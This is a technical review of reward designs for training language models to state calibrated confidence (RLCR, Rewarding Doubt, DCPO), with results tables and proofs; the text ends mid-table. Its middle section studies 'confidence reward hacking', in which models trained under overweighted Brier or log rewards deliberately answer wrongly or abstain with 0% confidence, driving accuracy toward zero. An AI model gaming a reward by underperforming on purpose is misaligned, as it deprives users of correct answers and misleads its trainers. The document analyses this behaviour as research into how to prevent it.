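Real training adjusts one set of parameters for all questions, so getting better at one can mean getting worse at another. Suppose a model could reach either a 50% chance of being right on each of two questions, or 90% on one and 5% on the other. The accuracy-only reward is higher for the first option (1.00 against 0.95). If the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, the RLCR reward is higher for the second (0.81 against 0.50), even though average accuracy is lower. More generally, RLCR gives less incentive than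 the accuracy-only reward to improve on hard questions. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the accuracy-only reward but only 0.02 to the RLCR reward. Raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.10 to the accuracy-only reward and 0.18 to the RLCR reward. Whether this matters in practice is an empirical question.

### How the two models were trained

The main experiments started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues trained it with GRPO, sampling 32 answers to each question, and left out the division by σ that can undermine calibration training. They also added a reward for correct formatting, weighted equally with the calibration reward. In the RLCR format, the model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence.

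One pair of models trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight passages, but the researchers had removed both relevant passages from a third of the questions and one from another third, so there were many questions on which the models should have been unsure. The main test used 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with both relevant passages present, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

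Another pair trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. The researchers kept only problems that had numerical answers, which a program can check reliably, and that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved at most 70% of the time.

RLCR and accuracy-only training differed in more than the reward. The accuracy-only model never had to write an analysis or a confidence during training. For the test, the researchers added a sentence to the end of its answer asking for a confidence between 0 and 100. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model also had a longer prompt with seven guidelines for analysing uncertainty. Any difference in accuracy could therefore come from the Brier term, the prompt or the extra writing.

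### Accuracy on the training tasks

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: accuracy-only | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: accuracy-only | ECE: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA with passages removed | 46.0% | 44.4% | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
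| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR scored 0.2 to 1.6 points lower on all three tests that resemble its training data, but none of these gaps is large enough to establish a loss. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.1. The test is too small to show that the loss is below one point, and it could easily fail to detect a two-point loss.

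Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct reached 61.3% accuracy with RLCR and 61.7% with accuracy-only training, while Qwen3-8B reached 61.8% with RLCR and 62.7% with accuracy-only training. Across all three models, accuracy was an average of 0.7 points lower with RLCR. Three small losses could still be chance, but if RLCR lowers accuracy on HotpotQA, it probably does so by around a point or less.

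Calibration improved less consistently. RLCR reduced ECE to 0.09 for OLMo-2 but only to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC was 0.58 for both models, compared with 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B, so their confidence was much less useful for choosing which answers to withhold.

Damani and colleagues report "no loss in accuracy" in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, but the phrase they use in the caption to their main results, "competitive accuracy", fits the evidence better. Average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell after mathematics training, so the MIT EECS news article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) overstates the result when it describes accuracy as maintained or improved even on those tasks.

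### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks

Outside the training domain, RLCR gained 2.3 points on average after HotpotQA training and lost 1.6 after mathematics training. The results for individual datasets make both averages look less like a general effect of the reward:

| Dataset | HotpotQA training: accuracy-only | HotpotQA training: RLCR | Mathematics training: accuracy-only | Mathematics training: RLCR |
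|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 90.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 38.6% | 45.4% | in domain | in domain |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 86.3% | in domain | in domain |
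| HotpotQA | in domain | in domain | 49.7% | 48.3% |

After HotpotQA training, almost all of the gain came from the two mathematics datasets, and the other four improved by only 0.2 points on average. On MATH-500, RLCR did not improve on the base model, which scored 46.8%, but it avoided most of the accuracy loss that accuracy-only training caused. That loss may have occurred because the model wrote short answers on HotpotQA and learned to reason too briefly for mathematics. In an October 2025 talk, Damani and colleagues said that no method improved accuracy outside the training domain.

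After mathematics training, RLCR's biggest accuracy losses were on GPQA and SimpleQA. GPQA has only 448 questions, and RLCR had gained on it after HotpotQA training, so the 6.7-point loss may be due in large part to variation between training runs. The 3.2-point loss on SimpleQA is better supported. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, and the two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. But these intervals don't include variation between training runs, and RLCR lost only 0.3 points on the same questions after HotpotQA training.

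Calibration also varied between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained on HotpotQA for accuracy alone had an ECE of 0.09, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.30. The accuracy-only model's ECE was low because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, which happened to match its 91% accuracy. The RLCR model was badly calibrated on this dataset, but its confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50, which is no better than chance.

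### The warm-started model

In mathematics, RLCR often produced generic uncertainty analyses with little connection to the steps of the solution. To improve them, Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 solutions from the base model. They fine-tuned the base model on these examples before starting RLCR.

This warm start improved calibration. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.08. But it also lowered accuracy outside that domain to 43.8%, with a drop from 90.1% to 77.6% on CommonsenseQA. The researchers first suggested that the cause might be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities.

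When they read the model's responses, they found a simpler problem. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an apparently random number in the answer field. They added a prompt instruction not to put numbers there when the question wasn't about mathematics, and out-of-domain accuracy rose to 49.8%. That recovered 6 of the 8.7 points between the warm-started model and the model trained only for accuracy.

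The researchers attribute most of the failure to formatting habits learned during the mathematics training, and consider forgetting a possible cause of the remaining gap. RLCR without the warm start did not show the formatting problem, so the fine-tuning must have contributed. For a user with the original prompt, the lost answers are real errors, but they are poor evidence that rewarding calibration makes a model worse at answering questions.

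With the new prompt, out-of-domain AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62 even though the model became more useful. This is probably because the prompt removed some errors that had been easy to rank below the correct answers.

### Accuracy and confidence together

The published results do not include risk-coverage curves, or the individual confidences needed to find accuracy at a fixed abstention rate. But a formula from Traub and colleagues gives AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC alone. Applying it to each dataset and averaging gives the approximate values below, which are not in the paper by Damani and colleagues. Lower values are better.

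| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy-only, stated confidence | Accuracy-only, answer probability | Accuracy-only, separate classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.185 | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.145 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA with passages removed | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.102 |
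| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.236 | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.226 |

RLCR's stated confidence scores better than the accuracy-only model's in every row. The accuracy-only model is a weak baseline here because its training doesn't reward useful confidence estimates. The other two columns pair the accuracy-only model's answers with confidence estimates from another source.

Answer probability is the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its final answer, and it requires no further training. On ordinary HotpotQA questions it has an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04, so RLCR could be equally good at ranking answers, but there is no sign that it is better. Answer probability is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36, but rescaling could correct much of that without changing the ranking.

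When relevant passages are missing, the AUROC of answer probability falls to 0.61, while RLCR reaches 0.80. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability of writing that answer afterwards is very high. That probability may therefore be as high when the model guessed for lack of evidence as when it found the answer in a passage.

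RLCR also has a better AUGRC than answer probability on all six unfamiliar datasets after HotpotQA training. On the two mathematics datasets, this is because RLCR is more accurate, since answer probability has the higher AUROC on both. On the other four, accuracy is nearly the same on average, and RLCR ranks the answers better. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers did not report answer probabilities for the RLCR model. If these also rank its answers well on HotpotQA, one could use them there and the model's stated confidence elsewhere.

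On mathematics, the separate classifier clearly outperforms RLCR, with an average AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 and almost the same accuracy. The warm-started model matches the classifier's AUROC, but its AUGRC is slightly worse, at 0.087 against 0.084.

RLCR clearly outperforms the classifier on unfamiliar tasks after HotpotQA training, but the two are nearly tied after mathematics training. A second version of the classifier, trained on squared error, has an AUGRC of 0.224 on the five other datasets, slightly better than RLCR's 0.226. Someone who needs to filter answers to mathematics problems, and has the compute to run a second model, would do better keeping accuracy-only training and adding a classifier. RLCR makes more sense when the questions are less predictable or a second model would take too much compute.

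### What the written analysis adds

The uncertainty analysis adds text to every RLCR answer. On HotpotQA, the answers gradually grew longer during training as the analyses improved.

Damani and colleagues tested whether the analysis contains useful information by training classifiers to judge answers from the text of either the RLCR model or the accuracy-only model. They removed the stated confidence from the RLCR text so that the classifier could not copy it. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were better calibrated when trained on the RLCR text, but at 7 billion parameters the two kinds of text worked about equally well. Apparently, a large classifier can find the signs of a doubtful answer in the solution itself, while a smaller one does better when they are written out.

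### Using confidence to vote

Stated confidence can also improve accuracy when a model answers the same question several times. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer and chooses the one with the highest total. If three samples give one answer with 30% confidence each and two give another with 70% each, the weighted vote chooses the second answer, by 1.4 to 0.9, while a majority vote chooses the first.

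Damani and colleagues tried this with the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than both a majority vote and the single most confident answer. They show the gain only in a graph and don't state its size. They also compared these methods on a single model, with the same number of samples for each. The accuracy-only model writes no uncertainty analysis, so it could probably produce more answers to vote on with the same number of tokens. The result therefore does not establish that RLCR is more accurate for a given number of tokens.

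A weighted vote helps only if the model gives different confidences to competing answers to the same question. Good calibration across a whole dataset does not guarantee this. In a rerun on mathematics problems, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that switching from majority to weighted voting lowered RLCR's average accuracy by 0.8 points, because the model used so few distinct confidence values that the weights were almost uninformative.

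## Confidence rewards that make wrong answers pay

RLCR pays for correct answers, so a model gains nothing by writing nonsense with 0% confidence, even though that would be perfectly calibrated. A reward for calibration alone lacks this safeguard. If the reward is just the negative Brier score, an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

−*p*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *p*)*p*² = −*p*(1 − *p*)

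An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of −0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0. A model that could answer most questions correctly would get the highest reward by answering nearly all of them wrongly.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking, and work out which rewards allow it. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence *q*. A right answer earns *f*(*q*) and a wrong one earns *g*(*q*), so the average reward is

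*p* · *f*(*q*) + (1 − *p*) · *g*(*q*)

### Doubling the Brier term

Adding a reward for correctness does not remove the problem if the calibration term is too heavy. Suppose we double the Brier term in RLCR, so that *f*(*q*) = 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² and *g*(*q*) = −2*q*². Honest confidence is still best for any given answer. Setting *q* = *p* gives an average reward of

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*)² − 2(1 − *p*)*p*² = *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

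This expected reward is negative whenever *p* is below 1/2, so on those questions the model gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, which earns 0. If the Brier term is weighted *k* times as heavily as in RLCR, the break-even value of *p* is 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0 for RLCR itself and 2/3 when the weight is tripled.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Adding it to the correctness reward without scaling it down gives *f*(*q*) = 1 + ln *q* and *g*(*q*) = ln(1 − *q*), and an honest answer then earns

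*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

on average. This is negative below *p* ≈ 0.65, so deliberate errors pay on even more questions.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | RLCR | Doubled Brier term | Unscaled log term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
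| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberate error, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### When a deliberate error never pays

Tan and colleagues prove exactly which pairs of *f* and *g* are safe. Honest confidence has to be the best choice for every *p*, so the slope of the average reward must be zero at *q* = *p*:

*p* · *f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) · *g*′(*p*) = 0

*f* must also never fall as confidence rises, and *g* must never rise. These requirements concern the stated confidence. To reward accuracy as well, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

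To see why that is enough, write the honest reward as *V*(*p*) = *p* · *f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) · *g*(*p*). When we differentiate it, the terms containing *f*′ and *g*′ cancel because of the equation above, leaving

*V*′(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*)

A better chance of being right therefore raises the reward wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. The gap between *f* and *g* is smallest at zero confidence, so only that point needs checking. RLCR just meets the condition, because both functions are 0 there. The doubled Brier term does not, because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

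The proof by Damani and colleagues covered only rewards that add a fixed bonus for correctness to a scoring rule. The new conditions also cover bonuses that vary with confidence. Accuracy-only training meets these conditions too, although its reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

Even where *V* rises with *p*, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. With the doubled Brier term, *V* is lowest at *p* = 1/4 and rises from there, so a model with a 40% chance of being right gains by improving slightly, but it would gain more from a deliberate error. The same problem affects a recipe from Tan and colleagues for making a model abstain when its chance of being right is below a chosen threshold *t*. The recipe subtracts *f*(*t*) from the reward for right answers and *g*(*t*) from the reward for wrong ones. Applied to RLCR with *t* = 25%, it makes the honest reward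 (*p* − 0.25)², while a deliberate error earns 0.0625. Abstaining then earns more than an honest attempt at any chance below 50%, which is twice the intended threshold.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it for 500 steps on each dataset, using a variant of GRPO that omits the division by σ. Every model, including the one trained only for accuracy, wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The comparison is therefore cleaner than the one by Damani and colleagues, whose two models had different prompts and output formats.

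Two of the datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems, and DeepMath is the harder of the two. The others are HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified, a version in which the researchers removed two of the ten passages that come with each question. They labelled a question easy if both removed passages were irrelevant, medium if one was relevant, and hard if both were relevant. An abstention counts as a wrong answer throughout.

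The table shows accuracy for some of the rewards tested. RLCR and the Brier-log hybrid, which has *f*(*q*) = *q* and *g*(*q*) = *q* + ln(1 − *q*), meet the conditions.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified, all | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
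| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Doubled Brier term | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% | 9.6% |
| Unscaled log term | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| RLCR | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 20.3% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8% | 26.4% | 64.4% | 40.1% | 19.2% |

Both calibration-only rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. The doubled Brier term did the same on DeepMath. On HotpotQA-Modified, it cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 42% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The proportional loss was largest on the hard questions, where the model was least likely to be right, as the theory predicts.

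The theory explains the results on the other datasets less well. Accuracy-only training reached 53% on the easy DeepMath questions, so the model could have learned to answer many of them with better than even odds. Doubling the Brier term still reduced accuracy on them to zero, possibly because the incentive depends on what the model can do during training, and at the start it solved only 16% of DeepMath problems. But starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell sharply on HotpotQA-Modified, where it started at 28%, and not on BigMath, where it started at 25%.

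On the hard BigMath problems, accuracy was about the same with the doubled Brier term (31.9%) as with accuracy-only training (32.3%), even though most attempts at these problems fail. The model's stated confidence averaged 46%, so it was still overconfident. A deliberately wrong answer earns more reward only on questions the model is unlikely to get right, and the model has to recognize those questions to exploit them. They may be easier to recognize when passages are missing than when a calculation is difficult. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking occurs.

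### Wrong answers that are really abstentions

The deliberate errors were mostly refusals to guess. Tan and colleagues show three questions from the last step of training with the doubled Brier term on HotpotQA-Modified, which they chose to illustrate the behaviour. The model responded to each question eight times. On one, all eight responses named the same company, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, six responses were variations on "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and two guessed "Hog" with 60% or 70%. On the third, all eight declined to answer.

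The researchers counted abstentions in experiments with two other models, using a separate language model as the judge. Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA-Modified, gave these results:

| Reward | Overall accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy, hard questions | Coverage, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 43.7% | 97% | 45% | 21.3% | 94% |
| Doubled Brier term | 37.0% | 71% | 52% | 13.8% | 47% |
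| Unscaled log term | 33.3% | 60% | 55% | 10.5% | 34% |

(The selective accuracies are calculated from the other columns.) Much of the loss therefore comes from answering less often. On hard questions, the model trained with the doubled Brier term lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Some users might prefer that, but they could also have filtered the accuracy-only model's answers by confidence. Averaged over all levels of coverage, filtering would have done slightly better. The AUGRC formula of Traub and colleagues, where lower is better, gives 0.223 for the accuracy-only model and 0.235 for the model trained with the doubled Brier term.

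Most measures of calibration reward this behaviour. For Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA-Modified, the scores were:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 42.0% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| RLCR | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.231 |
| Doubled Brier term | 28.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.277 |
| Unscaled log term | 9.5% | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.412 |

The model with 9.5% accuracy has the best ECE and AUROC, because each "Unknown" answer given with 0% confidence counts as a calibrated and correctly ranked error. The same model ranks last on AUGRC, calculated here from accuracy and AUROC.

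### Rewards that meet the conditions

Tan and colleagues tested seven rewards that meet the conditions and also make reporting honest confidence the single best choice. With Qwen2.5-3B, none of them reduced accuracy by more than 0.7 points on BigMath, 1.3 points on HotpotQA or 2.0 points on HotpotQA-Modified, compared with accuracy-only training. Excluding the hybrid, the largest loss on DeepMath was 3.2 points.

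Giving a log term less weight can also make it safe. The new weight, about 0.19 of the original, was chosen so that a deliberate error would not increase the reward even at the lowest confidence the model could state, about 0.5%. Accuracy was then 43.3% on DeepMath and 41.9% on HotpotQA-Modified, almost the same as with accuracy-only training. With the unscaled term, it had been 0.0% and 9.5%.

Meeting the conditions does not eliminate abstention. On the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, Qwen3-4B abstained 27% of the time before training. Accuracy-only training reduced this to 6%, but RLCR left it at 25% and the hybrid at 26%. Overall accuracy was 2.1 points lower with RLCR and 2.7 points lower with the hybrid than with accuracy-only training. Under these rewards, abstaining is never better than trying, but the expected reward for an answer that is unlikely to be correct is very small. Tan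 and colleagues suggest that abstention may explain the lower accuracy.

Results from the other models also show that an incentive does not determine what training produces. Gemma 4 E2B, trained for only 60 steps on HotpotQA-Modified, scored 42.0% with the unscaled log term and 39.8% with accuracy-only training. The doubled Brier term reduced its accuracy to 29.8%, although in theory the log term should lower accuracy more. Qwen3-4B reached its highest DeepMath score, 78.7%, with the unscaled log term. It scored 45.3% with accuracy-only training, but over half of the outputs from that run were in an invalid format, so the gap is weak evidence about the rewards' effects.

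### The unexplained failure of the hybrid

The Brier-log hybrid is the clearest exception among the safe rewards. Qwen2.5-3B scored 33% on easy DeepMath questions with the hybrid and 53% with accuracy-only training. The scores were 23% and 39% on medium questions, and 29% and 42% on hard ones. Under the conditions, a model can't benefit from deliberately answering wrong, so something else must explain the lower accuracy.

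Formatting failures do not explain it. After reinforcement learning, every Qwen2.5-3B model produced invalid outputs less than 1% of the time, and the researchers asked the model again whenever they could not read an answer.

Slow learning is a more plausible explanation. The hybrid penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, and at the start of training the model's stated confidence on DeepMath averaged 93%, but only 16% of its answers were right. A wrong answer with 93% confidence earns −1.73 under the hybrid and −0.86 under RLCR. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy generally improved more slowly under rewards that penalise overconfidence heavily. They propose that these rewards push the model towards its low-confidence responses, which are less often correct, so it has fewer correct responses to learn from.

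They did not test whether longer training would close the gap, and left the cause to future work. They also did not count abstentions for this model, so the hybrid may have made it worse at mathematics or just less likely to answer. With Qwen3-4B, the hybrid scored 74.2% on DeepMath, compared with 70.5% for RLCR.

The hybrid's 16-point overall loss in its DeepMath run could also be due to an unlucky training run. During some runs on HotpotQA-Modified, including one with accuracy-only training and one with RLCR, Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence settled at about 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy kept improving. Its written analyses still expressed high confidence, so it was probably using a 0-to-10 scale instead of the 0-to-100 one. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated these runs. They do not report repeating the hybrid's DeepMath run, so its loss is weak evidence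 about the reward itself.

### Rewarding only the confidence

Earlier methods, such as SaySelf (Xu et al., 2024), rewarded calibration without rewarding correct answers. According to Tan and colleagues, SaySelf first fine-tunes a model on how often its answers were correct, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. They class it among the methods that treat accuracy as secondary. But a reward for calibration alone encourages deliberate errors only if the reward can change the model's answers.

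*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by splitting each response into two steps. The model first writes an answer, which becomes a fixed part of the input, and then writes a confidence from 0 to 10. Training updates apply only to the confidence tokens. The reward is the log score alone, clipped to avoid infinite penalties. Because the answer is fixed, the model can improve this reward only by stating a better confidence.

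The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 63.1% on TriviaQA both before and after training. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A probe trained on the model's internal activations was slightly better calibrated, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.82. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with several correct answers each, accuracy went from 25.5% to 24.8%, well within the margin of error.

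Tan and colleagues also tested the log score alone, but applied the updates to the whole response, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The two experiments are not a controlled comparison because they used different models, datasets and training algorithms, but only the one that trained the answers gave the model an incentive to get them wrong.

Keeping the answers fixed during training does not guarantee that they will stay the same afterwards, because the same weights produce both the answers and the confidences. Across four other models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a gain of 1.4 points for Gemma-2-9B. Both changes are slightly larger than the roughly 1.2-point margin of error from the test questions. The average change was close to zero, so these results show no sign of a systematic loss.

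However, *Rewarding Doubt* compares its trained model with the original model, not with one trained for accuracy. On BigMath, accuracy-only training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 25% to 67%. A method that never rewards correct answers has no direct way to produce such a gain, so it needs a separate stage of accuracy training.

A later system, described in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), combines the two kinds of training in a model that diagnoses abdominal diseases. Training alternates between three objectives. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the correct diagnoses and ignores the token that holds the confidence score, reinforcement learning with the log reward trains its confidence, and a third objective teaches it which medical tests to request. The researchers found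 that alternating was much more stable than training on all three objectives at once.

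## Conflict between accuracy and calibration during training

RLCR and the other safe rewards are highest when the model gives its best answer with an honest confidence. Training could still reduce accuracy before the model reaches that point, or stop too early to reach it. Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, an update that improves its calibration tends to lower its accuracy. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), therefore trains the answer and the confidence with separate rewards.

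### The gradient-conflict proposition

The gradient of a quantity is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the quantity fastest. The gradients of two quantities conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step along either gradient then lowers the other quantity.

The proposition concerns a model's responses to a single question. Let *R* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let φ be the confidence that accompanies the response. Over all the responses the model might write, its accuracy is E[*R*] and its average confidence is *C* = E[φ]. Ma and colleagues assume that *C* is higher than the accuracy and that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones, so Cov(*R*, φ) > 0. The calibration loss grows as *C* rises further above the accuracy.

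Writing *g* for the gradient of a response's log probability, the two averages have gradients

∇E[*R*] = E[(*R* − E[*R*]) *g*]

∇*C* = E[(φ − *C*) *g*]

Because the model is overconfident, reducing the loss means lowering *C*. The calibration gradient is therefore −ℓ′∇*C*, where ℓ′ > 0 is the slope of the loss. The proof uses an inner product that measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. With that choice, the product of ∇E[*R*] and ∇*C* is Cov(*R*, φ), so the product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is

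−ℓ′ · Cov(*R*, φ) < 0

Lowering average confidence makes high-confidence responses less likely, and those are more often right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, with 90% confidence, and a wrong answer 60% of the time, with 80% confidence. If these are its only two responses, it can lower its average confidence of 84% only by giving the wrong answer more often. A real model can also keep the same answer and state a lower confidence, which is what calibration training is meant to teach.

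The proposition is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem that the best response to RLCR's reward is the most likely answer with calibrated confidence, because the theorem describes where training should end and the proposition describes only the direction of one step. The conflict also fades as training proceeds, because ℓ′ reaches zero once average confidence matches accuracy.

A conflict between gradients does not mean that accuracy falls. If the loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and it has the same weight as accuracy, a combined step raises accuracy by a fraction

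1 − 2(*C* − E[*R*]) · *d*

of what an accuracy-only step would achieve, where *d* is the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. In the example this is 1 − 2 × 0.44 × 0.1, or 91%. It can never be less than half. But training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower progress could still leave a model less accurate.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof holds accuracy fixed when differentiating the calibration loss. But the loss also shrinks when accuracy rises toward confidence. If the model in the example moves 10 points of probability from the wrong answer to the right one, its average confidence rises from 84% to 85% and its accuracy from 40% to 50%, so the gap narrows from 44 points to 35. If the loss is the squared gap, including this effect removes the conflict.

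RLCR's reward instead scores each response separately. At 90% confidence, its calibration term, a Brier score, subtracts 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so for a uniformly overconfident model this term also penalises right answers less. When the model is unsure, the term can penalise a wrong answer less than a right one. It subtracts 0.49 for a right answer with 30% confidence, but only 0.01 for a wrong answer with 10% confidence.

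The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response independently, which is not strictly possible in a network with shared parameters. The proposition therefore gives a possible reason for RLCR to lose accuracy, but it does not show that a loss is inevitable.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the ordinary accuracy reward. The confidence tokens receive

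−|stated confidence − target|

where the target is halfway between the accuracy of the whole group of sampled answers and the result for this answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If two of eight answers are right, the group's accuracy is 25%, so the target is 62.5% for the right answers and 12.5% for the wrong ones. The group average gives a steadier signal than a single result, and the individual result teaches the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

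DCPO trains accuracy and calibration at every step. It calculates a separate advantage for each reward and applies it only to the matching tokens. *Rewarding Doubt* also restricted its calibration updates to the confidence tokens, but it had no reward for accuracy.

The confidence reward also has a weakness, because it uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model cannot tell which two of its eight answers are right. Six of the eight confidence targets are 12.5%, so the model earns a better average reward by stating 12.5% than by stating 25%, its actual accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to the right confidence under a proper scoring rule, but that theorem does not cover the reward they use.

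### The mathematics results

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode off, on competition-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. The headline comparison uses AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. When every model had to state its confidence, the model trained only for accuracy scored 40.0%, the RLCR model 32.8% and the DCPO model 41.6%. Ma and colleagues present RLCR's lower score as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

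The results on the other tests differ. The table also shows results for the accuracy-only model when it is not asked to state its confidence. AMC23 and AMC24 are problem sets from an easier competition.

| Test | Accuracy-only, no confidence prompt | Accuracy-only, confidence prompt | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC23 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC24 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
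| AIME24 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME25 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

With the same confidence prompt, RLCR is more accurate on three of the five tests. It is less accurate only on the two AIME sets, which have 30 questions each and a standard error of around 9 points. The average gives each AIME set as much weight as the 500 questions of MATH-500, and RLCR would be ahead if every question counted equally.

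Asking the accuracy-only model for a confidence lowered its average by 3.0 points, more than the 0.9-point gap between it and RLCR. The same request lowered the original model's average by 2.6 points. RLCR was trained with the confidence prompt and the accuracy-only model was not, so neither column is a clean control. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by training their accuracy-only model to write a confidence too.

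The first column matters most to someone choosing between the finished models, because the accuracy-only model can be used without asking it for a confidence. In that column, RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than the accuracy-only model. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy while stating a confidence, so a model can evidently learn to state one without losing accuracy. Its answers were also about the same length, averaging 1,292 tokens compared with 1,300 for accuracy-only training.

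Ma and colleagues also tested CCGSPG, an earlier method that changes GRPO's objective according to the model's token probabilities. CCGSPG needs no confidence prompt, so it should again be compared with the first column. It averaged 57.6%, which is 2.8 points lower, and was less accurate on all five tests.

Accuracy and AUROC together give an approximate AUGRC through the formula of Traub and colleagues. These values are not in the paper, and lower is better:

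| Model and source of confidence | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
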